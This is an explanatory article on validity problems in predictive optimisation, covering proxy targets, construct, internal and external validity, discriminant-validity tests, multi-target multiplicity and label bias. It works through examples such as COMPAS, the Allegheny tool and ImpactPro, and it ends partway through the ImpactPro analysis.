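# Validity problems in predictive optimisation: how outcome proxies and optimisation targets mislead decisions about people

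## What predictive optimisation is and what validity means

Predictive optimisation means using machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. Machine learning covers any method where a computer fits a rule to past examples instead of applying a rule that people wrote. Judges consult such predictions when they decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Lenders use them to set interest rates, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and child protection offices to choose which families to investigate. The practice is routine in the United States. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite an estimate that over 60% of the population lives where courts use risk assessment tools before trial.

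A predictive optimisation system can predict the outcome in its records very well and still lead to bad decisions. The records may contain the wrong outcome, include the outcome for only some people, or contain outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. These are problems of validity, the degree to which a model and its evaluation estimate what the decision requires.

### The three criteria and their edges

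Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) coined the term "predictive optimisation" for using machine learning to predict future outcomes and then using those predictions to make decisions about individuals. Their paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, argues that such systems should count as illegitimate until their developers show otherwise. "Optimisation" refers to how the decision rule is made. A computer finds the weights that best predict the outcome, so nobody debates how much each consideration should count.

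They apply the definition to four ways of admitting students to a college. The college could take every applicant with a test score above some threshold and at least one extracurricular activity. People wrote that rule, so it involves no machine learning, even if a computer applies it. The college could train a model on its admissions officers' past decisions, but the model would imitate their judgement rather than forecast an outcome. It could rank high schools by predicted college performance and admit from the top of the list, but that forecast is about schools, not individual applicants. The college meets all three criteria only if it predicts each applicant's grade average at the end of the first year and admits those with high predictions.

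COMPAS, a score that American courts use to gauge whether a defendant will be re-arrested or miss a court date, is a clear case of predictive optimisation. Other systems fall outside the definition. Police use PredPol's forecasts to choose which areas to patrol, so the decision is not about a person. Indiana's welfare software applied eligibility rules that officials had written. Automated grading of essays for TOEFL, an English test, reproduces the marks that human graders gave to earlier essays. European law has similar boundaries. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's ban on predicting crime from profiling alone does not cover forecasts about places, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that only executes rules people wrote.

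None of these boundaries is sharp. Many risk scores come from logistic regression, an old statistical technique that, on one reading, the Commission's guidelines put outside the definition of AI. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues instead that regression falls within the law when officials use it to decide who may receive public assistance. Validity depends on where the weights came from much more than on the age of the technique, because a regression fitted to past outcomes inherits the faults in those outcomes just as a more elaborate model does. Early warning systems in schools show how close the neighbouring cases are. Such a system can be a plain rule that flags any pupil whose grade average drops below a set level, as *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) notes, or it can be a model trained on years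 of pupil records.

Predictive optimisation is hardest to distinguish from automated judgement. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan warn that many seemingly objective targets are really human judgements. (The chapter also uses "predictive optimisation" more loosely, to include area patrols.) Some of Wang and colleagues' own examples have such targets. The target of Facebook's suicide-prediction tool is an earlier assessment that someone was at high risk. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child maltreatment in a Pennsylvania county, predicts placement in foster care. Officials and courts decide on placements, so the tool partly predicts their decisions. Wang and colleagues concede the general point and treat their definition as an ideal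 type, which real systems match more or less closely. A system may also fall short of this ideal type because a person weighs the score alongside other things.

### What it replaces

Much of the appeal of predictive optimisation comes from the weaknesses of the older ways of making these decisions, bureaucratic rules and human judgement. Johnson and Zhang (2022), in *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?*, ask researchers to compare algorithms with the rules that a bureaucracy would otherwise use. To write such rules, officials typically agree loosely that help should go to the deserving, pick attributes that seem relevant, divide each into categories and combine the categories. A household might qualify, for example, if it is poor and has some minimum number of members. Officials seldom state the goal exactly or check whether the rule serves it. In housing assistance, Johnson and Zhang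 found that authorities prioritised veterans over households with especially heavy rents, although relieving those households was closer to the policy's basic aim.

Human judgement has different faults. Two caseworkers may treat the same family differently, and their time is expensive, though they can notice things that forms don't record. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) gives consistency as the reason organisations turn to rules and algorithms, but its results suggest that allowing a limited number of human overrides can improve welfare.

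A model treats identical records identically. It is also cheap because it runs on data the institution already holds. AI as Normal Technology's *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)* identifies this as a selling point. The makers of Velogica, a life insurance system, say that fewer than 5% of applications need a human underwriter. The more interesting attraction is that someone has to write down what the model should predict, so a goal that rule-makers could leave vague becomes a named quantity that others can inspect and dispute.

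These advantages are real, but the comparison can make the model look better than it is. Wang and colleagues point out that simple formulas, which a clerk could work out by hand, predict about as well as machine learning on a range of tasks, and that officials could test their rules too. An explicit target also has a drawback. A college that wants scholarship, leadership and a varied student body, and also wants to weigh need, must combine all of these into one number or leave some out.

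### From a goal to a decision

A fictional school district has 1,000 pupils about to enter ninth grade, the first year of high school, and enough money for 100 places in a tutoring programme. The district wants more pupils to finish school. To award the places, it needs to know how likely each pupil is to give up on school. This is the construct, written Y\*, and no database contains it. So the district chooses a target variable that its database does contain, Y, which is 1 if a pupil lacks a diploma four years after starting and 0 otherwise. A pupil who moved to another state may be recorded as 1, the same as a pupil who stopped attending.

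For each pupil in earlier year groups, the district's training data contain a set of attributes, X, such as grades, absences and test scores, and a label, the recorded value of Y. The computer fits a model to these pairs. For a new pupil with attributes x, the model produces a score that estimates the probability P(Y = 1 | X = x). Any such score assumes that a person placed in a group with comparable characteristics will behave similarly. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* quote a 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA in which the EU's Court of Justice described this assumption.

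Institutions usually turn scores into decisions with a threshold t, giving a place to every pupil whose score exceeds t. Liu and colleagues write that an institution can choose t by weighing the harm of one kind of error against the harm of the other, or its budget can determine t. In the fictional district the budget determines t, which falls just below the hundredth-highest score. Whether a given pupil gets a tutor therefore depends partly on who else is in the year group. Moon and Guha (2026) want researchers to pay more attention to the ranks and weights that set priority in public systems, and less to the model alone. Once the list is drawn up, a counsellor reads it and follows it or departs from it. Four years later, each pupil's outcome, which the tutoring may have changed, joins the data for the next model.

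Wisconsin has run a system of this type since 2012, which Perdomo, Britton and colleagues describe in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023). The state computes scores for pupils in grades 5 to 8 from more than 40 attributes and uses the scores to divide the pupils into risk groups. High school counsellors use the groups to sort each new intake. The state recommends, but does not require, that counsellors start with the high-risk group.

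In other fields the construct and the target variable stand at varying distances from each other, as these examples from Wang and colleagues show.

| System | Construct | Target variable | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (courts) | Pre-trial risk | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Release or detain; amount of bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool (child protection) | Child maltreatment | Foster care placement or repeated referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
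| ImpactPro (health care) | Medical risk | Health care costs | Entry to a programme of extra care |
| Upstart (lending) | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| HireVue (hiring) | Job performance | Job success after joining a firm | Whether to hire or interview further |

### Reading the accuracy figures

Before using its model, the district tests it on an earlier year group whose records it left out of the training. Suppose that 150 of those 1,000 pupils left without a diploma, and that 60 of the 150 were among the 100 pupils with the highest scores. The other 40 pupils in the top 100 are false positives, because the model flagged them but they graduated. The 90 pupils outside the top 100 who left without a diploma are false negatives. The remaining 810 pupils had lower scores and graduated.

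The model was therefore right about 870 pupils, an accuracy of 87%. Predicting that everyone would graduate would have been right about 850. When an outcome is uncommon, accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model predicts it. A fairer comparison is with a lottery for the 100 places, which would have reached about 15 of the future leavers, while the model reached 60. Even a perfect forecast would have missed 50 of the 150 leavers because there were only 100 places, so the model's 90 misses were not all prediction errors.

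Developers more often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the district, pairing each of the 150 leavers with each of the 850 graduates gives 127,500 pairs, and an AUC of 0.84 means that the leaver has the higher score in 107,100 of them. Most of these pairs lie far from the cut-off, where the decision was never in doubt, so the AUC is a loose guide to how well the model picks the top 100. There is also no agreed minimum for an acceptable AUC. Leutner and colleagues, who reported values between 0.68 and 0.81 for HireVue's models, took anything above 0.60 to separate two groups "fairly well". Wang and colleagues object that Leutner and colleagues gave no evidence for that standard.

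Scores are calibrated when they match observed rates, so about 20% of pupils with a score of 20% should leave without a diploma. The AUC doesn't measure calibration, because halving every score would keep the pupils in the same order and leave the AUC unchanged. Halving the scores wouldn't harm the district's decisions, since it takes the top 100, but miscalibration can do great harm where officials act on a fixed level of risk. The Public Safety Assessment, an American bail tool, is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some places using the tool, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data, which leaves the thresholds badly miscalibrated and leads to over-detention.

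A score can sort people well and still be wrong about most of those it flags. In Wisconsin, Perdomo and colleagues found that nearly 97% of pupils in the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with about 90% statewide and 70% of the high-risk group. How much these errors matter depends on how the label is used. A false positive in a tutoring scheme uses up a place, while one in a bail hearing can jail someone who would have come back to court and broken no law.

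### Three kinds of validity

In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) describe these systems using terms that social scientists developed for tests and experiments. Construct validity is how well the target variable, and so the score, reflects the construct. Internal validity is how well the claims made for a model hold in the setting where its developers built and tested it. External validity is how well those claims hold for the people, places and times an institution will apply it to. Coston and colleagues put validity ahead of fairness and similar values because, they argue, it is hard to judge whether a score is fair before knowing what it measures.

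High accuracy on test data does not establish any of the three on its own. Developers commonly split one set of records at random, fit the model to one part and test it on the other. A fault found throughout the records will be in both parts, so the test cannot reveal it.

Such a test cannot establish construct validity because it compares scores only with Y, not with Y\*. A model that predicts re-arrest accurately may predict crime badly, since many offences lead to no arrest and police arrest some groups more often than others for similar conduct. Assessing construct validity requires evidence from outside the test, such as a second measure of the same construct.

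Internal validity can fail even when a model is used in the same district that supplied its data. Suppose that in earlier years counsellors arranged extra lessons for pupils who failed mathematics, and that the lessons worked, so the records show those pupils graduating at ordinary rates. The model gives them low risk scores, and the test counts those scores as correct, which they are as long as the lessons continue. But the district wants to know who will leave school if nobody steps in, and the model underestimates that risk for these pupils. Coston and colleagues therefore ask developers for a defensible causal account of why each attribute bears on the outcome, which accuracy figures cannot provide.

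External validity fails when the people in the records differ from the people the institution will decide about. A bank has repayment records only for applicants it lent to, so a test on those records leaves out everyone it turned away. A model can also perform worse in a new setting. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, released a tool in 2017 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening condition, and claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. When Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it independently in 2021, they measured an AUC of 0.63. The tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

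## When the target variable is not what the decision-maker cares about

The sepsis tool disappointed because it predicted poorly. A tool that predicts its target variable well can also mislead if that variable is a poor stand-in for the construct, which is what the decision-maker cares about. Wang and colleagues call this target-construct mismatch. They argue that it undercuts claims of accuracy, since developers can measure accuracy only against the target.

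In the fictional school district, the model put 60 of the 150 pupils recorded as leaving without a diploma into the top 100. Suppose that 30 of the 150 had moved to other states and graduated there, and that 20 of those 30 were among the 60, perhaps because pupils who move often also miss a lot of school. The model would then have found 40 of the 120 real leavers (33%), not 60 of 150 (40%) as recorded. Pupils who finished school would have received 60 of the 100 places, instead of the recorded 40. The district would still calculate an AUC of 0.84 from its records.

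### Where the mismatch comes from

Often nobody can observe the construct. Child maltreatment mostly happens in private, so the Allegheny tool predicts foster placements and repeated reports instead. A malicious call from a neighbour can count as a repeated report, and maltreatment that nobody reports counts towards neither outcome. Welfare fraud is hard to observe because it depends on what the claimant intended. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes how the UK's Department for Work and Pensions used any inaccuracy in a claim as its proxy for fraud, so a claimant who misread the form got the same label as one who lied.

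In other cases, nobody has defined the goal precisely. HireVue's customers want employees who perform well, but Wang and colleagues report that the models predict the number of sales for sales representatives, staying a year for flight attendants, and average client ratings for tutors. Colleges that buy Navigate, software that identifies students at risk of dropping out, have variously chosen to predict enrolment the following autumn, graduation within four years, and graduation at any time. A student who takes an autumn off and graduates in the fifth year counts as a dropout under the first two definitions and a success under the third. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed data scientists about how they construct such targets. "Bricolage" means building something from whatever is to hand.

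Even a precise goal may have several parts. A sales representative who closes many deals may be rude to customers and unhelpful to colleagues, so a firm that hires on predicted sales can end up selling less overall. In child protection, staff who take calls want to find every child at risk, including those the county could help without removing them from home. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, point out that foster placement, as a target, would miss these children even if every placement were justified. They also worry that once staff rely on the scores, the agency may mainly investigate families it will go on to separate. It may then neglect children it could have helped in other ways, and families may come to see it as an adversary.

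The institution's goal may also differ from the public's. For example, police may want to issue as many speeding tickets as possible, while the public wants safer roads. The number of tickets would then accurately measure progress towards the wrong goal. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, distinguish construct validity from the question of whether a construct is the right one to pursue.

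The remedy depends on which of these problems is present. Better records help when the construct is merely hard to observe, but not when a college hasn't decided what counts as dropping out. When the goal itself is wrong, better records make things worse because the system optimises for that goal more efficiently.

### A problem that psychologists met first

Psychologists have long had to measure things they cannot see, such as intelligence and depression. Coston traces construct validity to a 1955 article by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Coston credits a 1959 article by Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske with the idea that researchers must also show that a measure does not capture something else.

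Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing the correlations. Suppose researchers measure depression and anxiety, each by a questionnaire and by a clinician's rating. The two measures of depression should agree more closely than the two questionnaires do. If the questionnaires agree more closely, they may be reflecting something else, such as a habit of ticking the extreme boxes. According to Coston and colleagues, researchers similarly struggled to show that tests of social intelligence measured anything separate from mental alertness.

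Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought this tradition to machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness*. They argue that computer scientists tend to conflate a construct with its operationalisation, the procedure that turns it into a number, and so overlook the assumptions that connect the two. Their simplest example is using income to measure socioeconomic status. This assumes that status equals income, and usually also that recorded income equals real income. The first assumption fails for an artist with a large inheritance and small earnings, and the second for anyone whose pay is recorded inaccurately. Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is a matter of degree, supported by evidence and argument.

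### Four checks that a system could fail

**Content validity** is the extent to which a measure covers the whole construct and nothing else. Checking it means listing what belongs to the construct and seeing what the target leaves out. Many American school districts rate teachers with "value-added" models, which estimate each teacher's effect on pupils' test scores. These models measure past work rather than forecast anything, but they fail this check because they measure only one part of teaching, raising test scores. COMPAS also lacks content validity, because its target misses many crimes and includes false arrests.

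Testing **convergent validity** means checking whether a score agrees with other good measures of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach cite Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher who got a low value-added score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. One case proves little by itself, because the reviews might have been wrong. Agreement can also mislead. COMPAS scores would probably correlate with other scores built on arrest data, but this would show only that they share a proxy.

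**Discriminant validity** requires that a score not track a different construct more closely than the relation between the two constructs justifies. The Allegheny tool draws on records of public services, which contain little about parents who can pay for therapy privately. Wang and colleagues suggest that it could therefore be predicting poverty instead of maltreatment. A county could check by comparing families with similar evidence of harm but different use of public services. If the heavier users got much higher scores, the tool would be measuring contact with the state.

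In this tradition, **predictive validity** means that a score predicts some *other* outcome that ought to go with the construct, not that it is accurate on held-out data. The best defence of the Allegheny target is of this kind. Coston and colleagues report that Rhema Vaithianathan and others compared the tool's scores for foster placement with hospital records, and found that the scores also identified children at heightened risk of a later emergency visit or hospital stay because of injury. Vaithianathan's team concluded that placement was a reasonable proxy for harm. The hospital records are useful evidence because they are independent of the courts that decide on placements, but they cover only part of the construct, since much neglect never leads to an injury that a hospital treats. Cost as a proxy for health need fails a similar check, because Black and white patients with the same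 predicted costs differ in health.

All four checks require a reasonably stable measure. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 on a value-added model one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much.

### Asking an oracle

Coston and colleagues sketch a protocol for asking an agency such questions before anyone builds a model. They prefer open questions to a checklist because they think checklists for releasing software encourage people to assume that release is the default. The protocol has five parts: a description of the decision, a set of questions for each of construct, internal and external validity, and a weighing of any faults against the benefits the agency expects.

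The second part contains the most useful exercise. The agency imagines an oracle that can answer any question about the future and writes down what it would ask. For a child protection hotline, the question might be whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The agency then lists the outcomes it has data on and describes how each differs from the oracle's answer, and for which families.

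In their worked example, the hotline could predict either a repeat report, perhaps within six months, or removal from home within two years. The agency can observe repeat reports for every family, whether or not it investigated, but a repeat report can occur without any harm, and at the same level of risk it is more likely for poor families and families of colour. Removal is closer to serious harm, but the agency can observe it only where it investigated. An agency that writes down these faults at least chooses with knowledge of them, and outsiders can dispute its choice. Coston and colleagues present the protocol as an outline whose detailed questions would need input from practitioners and the people affected. It is a reasonable proposal, but it does not yet have a record of preventing bad models.

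### Testing for the wrong target

Coston's 2026 paper turns one of the four checks, discriminant validity, into a statistical test. The idea comes from falsification in science, where a claim gains support by passing a test it would probably have failed if it were false. Here the claim is that a model predicts what its developers intended and not something else.

The analyst starts with a finished model and chooses two kinds of outcome. *Permissible proxies* are imperfect but acceptable stand-ins for the construct. For a law school that wants to admit people who will do well, they might be first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. An *impermissible proxy* is something the model should not be predicting, such as an applicant's race. It doesn't have to be a sensitive attribute. For a tool that diagnoses depression, it could be chronic pain, which often accompanies depression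 but needs different treatment.

The test then runs as follows.

1. The analyst recalibrates the model's scores separately for each outcome, using records set aside for the purpose. This converts one score into, say, a probability of passing the bar and a probability of being white.
2. For each person and each outcome, the analyst calculates a loss, which is small when the probability was close to what happened. One common choice, the log loss, is −ln(p), where p is the probability assigned to the actual result.
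3. With one permissible proxy, the analyst subtracts its loss from the loss on the impermissible proxy for each person, and tests whether the differences tend to be above zero.
4. With several permissible proxies, the analyst ranks each person's losses from lowest to highest and averages the rank of the impermissible one. With three permissible proxies there are four ranks, so the average would be 2.5 if the model predicted all four outcomes equally well. The analyst shuffles the losses within each person many times to see how often chance produces an average as high as the real one.

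The test returns one of two results. "Discriminant" means there is good evidence that the model predicts the permissible outcomes better than the impermissible one. When the model doesn't, the test wrongly returns this result at most 5% of the time. "Indiscriminant" is inconclusive, because the model may not predict the permissible outcomes better, or the sample may be too small to show that it does. A model that predicts race to some extent does not necessarily fail, since race and law school grades are correlated for historical reasons. A "discriminant" result also doesn't show that the permissible proxies were good ones.

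| Scores tested | Impermissible proxy | p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, ordinary model | Gender | about 0 | Discriminant |
| Law school, ordinary model | Race | about 1 | Inconclusive |
| Law school, model trained to hide gender | Gender | about 0 | Discriminant |
| Law school, model trained to hide race | Race | about 1 | Inconclusive |
| COMPAS | Being under 25 | about 1 | Inconclusive |
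| COMPAS | Being Black | 0.0255 | Inconclusive |

The law school models predict whether an applicant's first-year grades will be above the median, using only an admissions test score and undergraduate grades. Of the four outcomes, the ordinary model predicted race best for 91% of people and gender worst for 46%. Its AUC was also higher for race (0.89) than for first-year grades (0.63), the outcome Coston trained it to predict.

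The race verdicts need more caution than the table suggests. In these data 93% of people are white, and so lopsided an outcome is easy to predict with low loss. Assigning everyone a 93% chance of being white gives an average log loss of about 0.25, compared with 0.69 for assigning everyone a 50% chance of above-median grades. So even an uninformative model that gave every applicant the same score would have a lower loss on race than on grades after recalibration. Coston introduced recalibration to remove the effect of different base rates, but it does not remove this part of the effect.

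For the ordinary model, the AUC still supports the conclusion because it doesn't depend on how common each group is. The model trained to hide race is harder to judge. Its scores correlated less with race (0.10) than with first-year grades (0.16), and it would have passed without recalibration. Coston takes its failure after recalibration as a sign that the scores still held recoverable information about race. That may be true, but the uneven base rate could explain the failure on its own.

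The COMPAS test used re-arrest within two years as the permissible proxy. Coston chose age as an impermissible one because earlier research found that age and prior offences account for most of what such models predict, so the scores may do little more than flag young people. The AUCs are close, at 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. After a correction for testing two hypotheses, the significance threshold was 0.025, and the result for race missed it by about 0.0005. Coston notes that even if it had passed, re-arrest might still have been a poor proxy for offending. The age result also has the base-rate problem, since people under 25 were a minority of defendants.

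If a model fails, Coston advises developers to get more data and, if the model fails again, to reconsider the target. They should not keep adjusting the model until it passes, because repeated attempts make a false pass more likely.

### When several targets are defensible

A decision-maker who reconsiders the target may find several candidates, none clearly best. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) studied how much the choice among them affects the people being assessed. It extended earlier work on "predictive multiplicity", the finding that models with almost equal accuracy can make different predictions about the same person.

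An institution with several targets can predict each one, put the predictions on a common scale and add them up with weights:

ŷ(x) = α₁ŷ₁(x) + α₂ŷ₂(x) + … + α_Kŷ_K(x)

Each ŷ_k is the prediction for one target, and the weights α are non-negative and sum to 1. Using a single target is the special case in which that target gets all the weight. Allegheny County's tool for prioritising homeless people for housing combines several predictions in roughly this way. It adds up the predicted chances of three outcomes within a year: inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency room visits.

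Suppose the fictional district predicts both leaving without a diploma and frequent absence. Pupil A scores 2.0 on the first outcome and 0 on the second, while pupil B scores 0.5 and 1.2. With equal weights, pupil A ranks higher (1.0 to 0.85). With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, pupil B does (0.92 to 0.8). If one place is left, who gets it depends on the weights, and the district cannot work out from the data which weights are right.

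Watson-Daniels and colleagues used a partly synthetic version of a hospital's records to measure how the choice of target affects which patients are selected for extra care. They considered three targets: total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic illnesses. Changing the weights on these targets could change the decision in nearly 5% of cases, while switching between nearly equally accurate models of a single target could change only about 1% to 2%. In these data, the choice of target could therefore change more decisions than the choice of model, which is where developers usually put their effort.

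The choice of target also affected which groups were selected. When Watson-Daniels and colleagues selected the top 3% of patients, the models differed by less than five percentage points in the share of most outcomes that their selected patients accounted for, but the share of Black patients differed by more than ten points. A target weighted 95% on chronic illness and 5% on total cost selected a high share of Black patients while still doing reasonably well on both of its components. The researchers had searched for the weights that would maximise that share, so an arbitrary mixture may not achieve the same result.

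The same method identifies people who would receive the same decision whichever weights were chosen. When the hospital had places for 10% of patients, more than half of those selected were selected under every set of weights. An institution can defend these selections to anyone who accepts the candidate targets. To defend the others, it has to justify its weights with a judgement about what the programme is for.

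De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a different way to use more than one source. They found that call workers in child protection rated some kinds of cases as high risk when a model trained on foster placement did not. Their method trains a second model to predict the workers' decisions, then checks whether each confident prediction rests on the past decisions of many workers or just a few. Where many workers appear to agree, the method uses their decision as the label, and elsewhere it uses the recorded outcome. This made the model significantly more precise for the cases that placement had missed. But workers can agree because they share a prejudice, and De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the data alone cannot rule this out. The method also gives up some of the original appeal of predictive optimisation, because human judgement is again part of the target.

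### The objection that every measure is a proxy

An imperfect target variable is not enough reason to reject a predictive model. Social scientists have always used proxies to study poverty and intelligence, and caseworkers and written rules rely on them too. Most of what governments know about their citizens also comes from imperfect proxies.

Wang and colleagues reply that researchers mostly use proxies to study groups, while these systems use them to decide about individuals. Simple statistics support this distinction. Jacobs and Wallach model the nth measurement of someone's height as the true height plus an error, ĥₙ = h + εₙ. If the errors are random and centred on zero, the average of many measurements approaches h. A researcher who compares dropout rates in two large districts can rely on this, because pupils wrongly recorded as leavers roughly offset pupils wrongly recorded as graduates.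 But a pupil who misses a tutoring place because of one such error is not helped by the opposite error in someone else's file.

Britain's Universal Credit, a benefit whose payments depend on monthly income, shows how a recorded variable can differ from what the decision-maker cares about, even for one person. The system added up the wages a claimant received in a one-month window. Jacobs and Wallach recount a Human Rights Watch example of someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April. If both fell in the same window, the system recorded a monthly wage of £2,000 and cut the next benefit payment. The recorded total for the year could have been exactly right, but the claimant would still have had less to live on in May. The system applied an ordinary rule rather than a prediction, so the example also supports the objection that bad proxies are not unique to models.

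The reply is strongest when a single error can do serious harm, as when a county investigates a family. It is weaker for the tutoring scheme, because the district cares about the total number of future leavers it reaches, and it can still reach far more of them by using a noisy target than by holding a lottery. So the reply supports asking for better evidence about a proxy the more harm a mistake can do, but it doesn't support rejecting proxies altogether.

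It also makes research look slightly more reliable than it is, because averaging removes only random error. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, but men did so more often and by larger amounts. Collecting more profiles would not remove the resulting bias from a comparison of men's and women's heights.

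## When labels are wrong more often for some people than for others

Men on the dating websites exaggerated their height more than women did, so averaging over more profiles would not have corrected a comparison of men's and women's heights. The labels used to train a model can have the same problem, called label bias, in which the error differs systematically between groups of people. A model fitted to such labels reproduces the error, and testing it on held-out records won't reveal it.

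Suppose 1,000 defendants from each of two neighbourhoods, Northside and Southside, go home to await trial. In each neighbourhood, 200 (20%) commit an offence before the trial. Police patrol Northside more heavily, so they catch half of the offenders there but only a quarter of those in Southside. Police therefore record 100 re-arrests in Northside (10%) and 50 in Southside (5%). A model that predicts re-arrest from addresses will give Northside defendants a score of 10% and Southside defendants a score of 5%. These scores are perfectly calibrated to the recorded rates, but they make Northside defendants look twice as risky. A court that detained everyone scoring above 8% would jail all the Northside defendants and none of the Southside ones.

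The lack of a re-arrest is also weaker evidence in Southside than in Northside that a defendant did not offend. Among defendants without a re-arrest, 150 of 950 in Southside (16%) committed an offence, compared with 100 of 900 in Northside (11%), but the court's data does not show this difference.

### Problems that look similar

Label bias is different from random error. If police caught a random half of the offenders in each neighbourhood, the recorded rate would be 10% in both. The scores would be too low by the same factor for everyone, so they would still rank people in the right order. More data helps with random error, but with label bias it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

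Label bias is also different from having too little data about a group. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared the two problems using seven well-known datasets. In some runs they removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data, and in others they changed some of that group's positive labels to negative. They then used unaltered test records to measure the gap between groups in the share of positive cases that the model found. In a set of chest X-rays, the gap between men and women started at 1 percentage point. It grew to 6 points when they removed every woman from the training data, 9 when they changed a fifth of the women's positive labels, and 48 when they changed all of them.

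The pattern did not hold in every dataset. In one income dataset, removing all the women did as much damage as changing a fifth of their positive labels to negative, and in the COMPAS data neither change had a clear effect. Ceccon and colleagues found that biased labels did the most harm when a model could infer group membership from the other attributes. The model can then learn a falsely low rate of positive outcomes for that group alone, whereas otherwise the error spreads across everyone. They also suggest that when a fifth of a group's positive labels are wrongly recorded as negative, it may be better to leave the group out of the training data. The evidence for this is weak, because most of the differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. They also used the original labels as their undamaged baseline, though in the COMPAS data those labels are themselves a proxy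 for offending.

A third problem is that measures of fairness can conflict. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants in Broward County, Florida, more often than white ones. Defenders of the tool replied that its scores were calibrated, so that a given score meant about the same chance of re-arrest for both groups. Several researchers then proved that an imperfect tool cannot meet both standards when the groups' re-arrest rates differ, as *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) recounts. Suppose that 40% of one group and 20% of another reoffend, that a tool flags half of the reoffenders in each group, and that half of the people it flags in each group reoffend. Per 1,000 people, the tool wrongly flags 200 of the 600 non-reoffenders in the higher-rate group (33%) and 100 of the 800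 in the lower-rate group (12.5%). This conflict would arise even if every label were correct, so it is separate from label bias, which can occur even when two groups behave identically, as in Northside and Southside.

### Cost as a measure of illness

Work on label bias in this field began with a commercial tool that predicts health care costs. The original study did not name the tool, but news reports in 2019 identified it as ImpactPro. Hospitals and insurers used it to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which offers people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

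For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the tool's scores for patients of one large academic hospital, along with its inputs, its target variable and data on the patients' later health. Outside researchers rarely get all of these. The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, all insured. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme, and the hospital asked the doctors of other patients above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

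Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory tests and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at the same scores, so the gap did not come only from how doctors record diagnoses.

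Yet the tool predicted its target, cost, about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and white patients $34,059. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995. Checking calibration against costs would therefore have revealed almost nothing wrong. But at the same cost, Black patients tended to be sicker. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients. Across the whole sample they cost more on average, but by less than their worse health would imply.

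Obermeyer and colleagues give two kinds of explanation. Poorer patients find it harder to get care, even when insured, because of transport, work or childcare. Race may also affect treatment directly, through doctors' attitudes or patients' distrust. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to white doctors. The developers had already excluded race from the tool's inputs, but this did not help because the bias was in the label.

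The study's most quoted result is that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of automatic places from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation that replaced white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps went in only one direction and relied on patients' actual illnesses, which no model could know in advance. The 46.5% is therefore better read as a measure of the size of the disparity than as a forecast of a better model's results.

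To test the effect of a better label, they trained three new models on the same inputs, each with a different target. For each model, the table shows the top 3% of patients' share of all costs and illness, and how many of those patients were Black.

| Target variable | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
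| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

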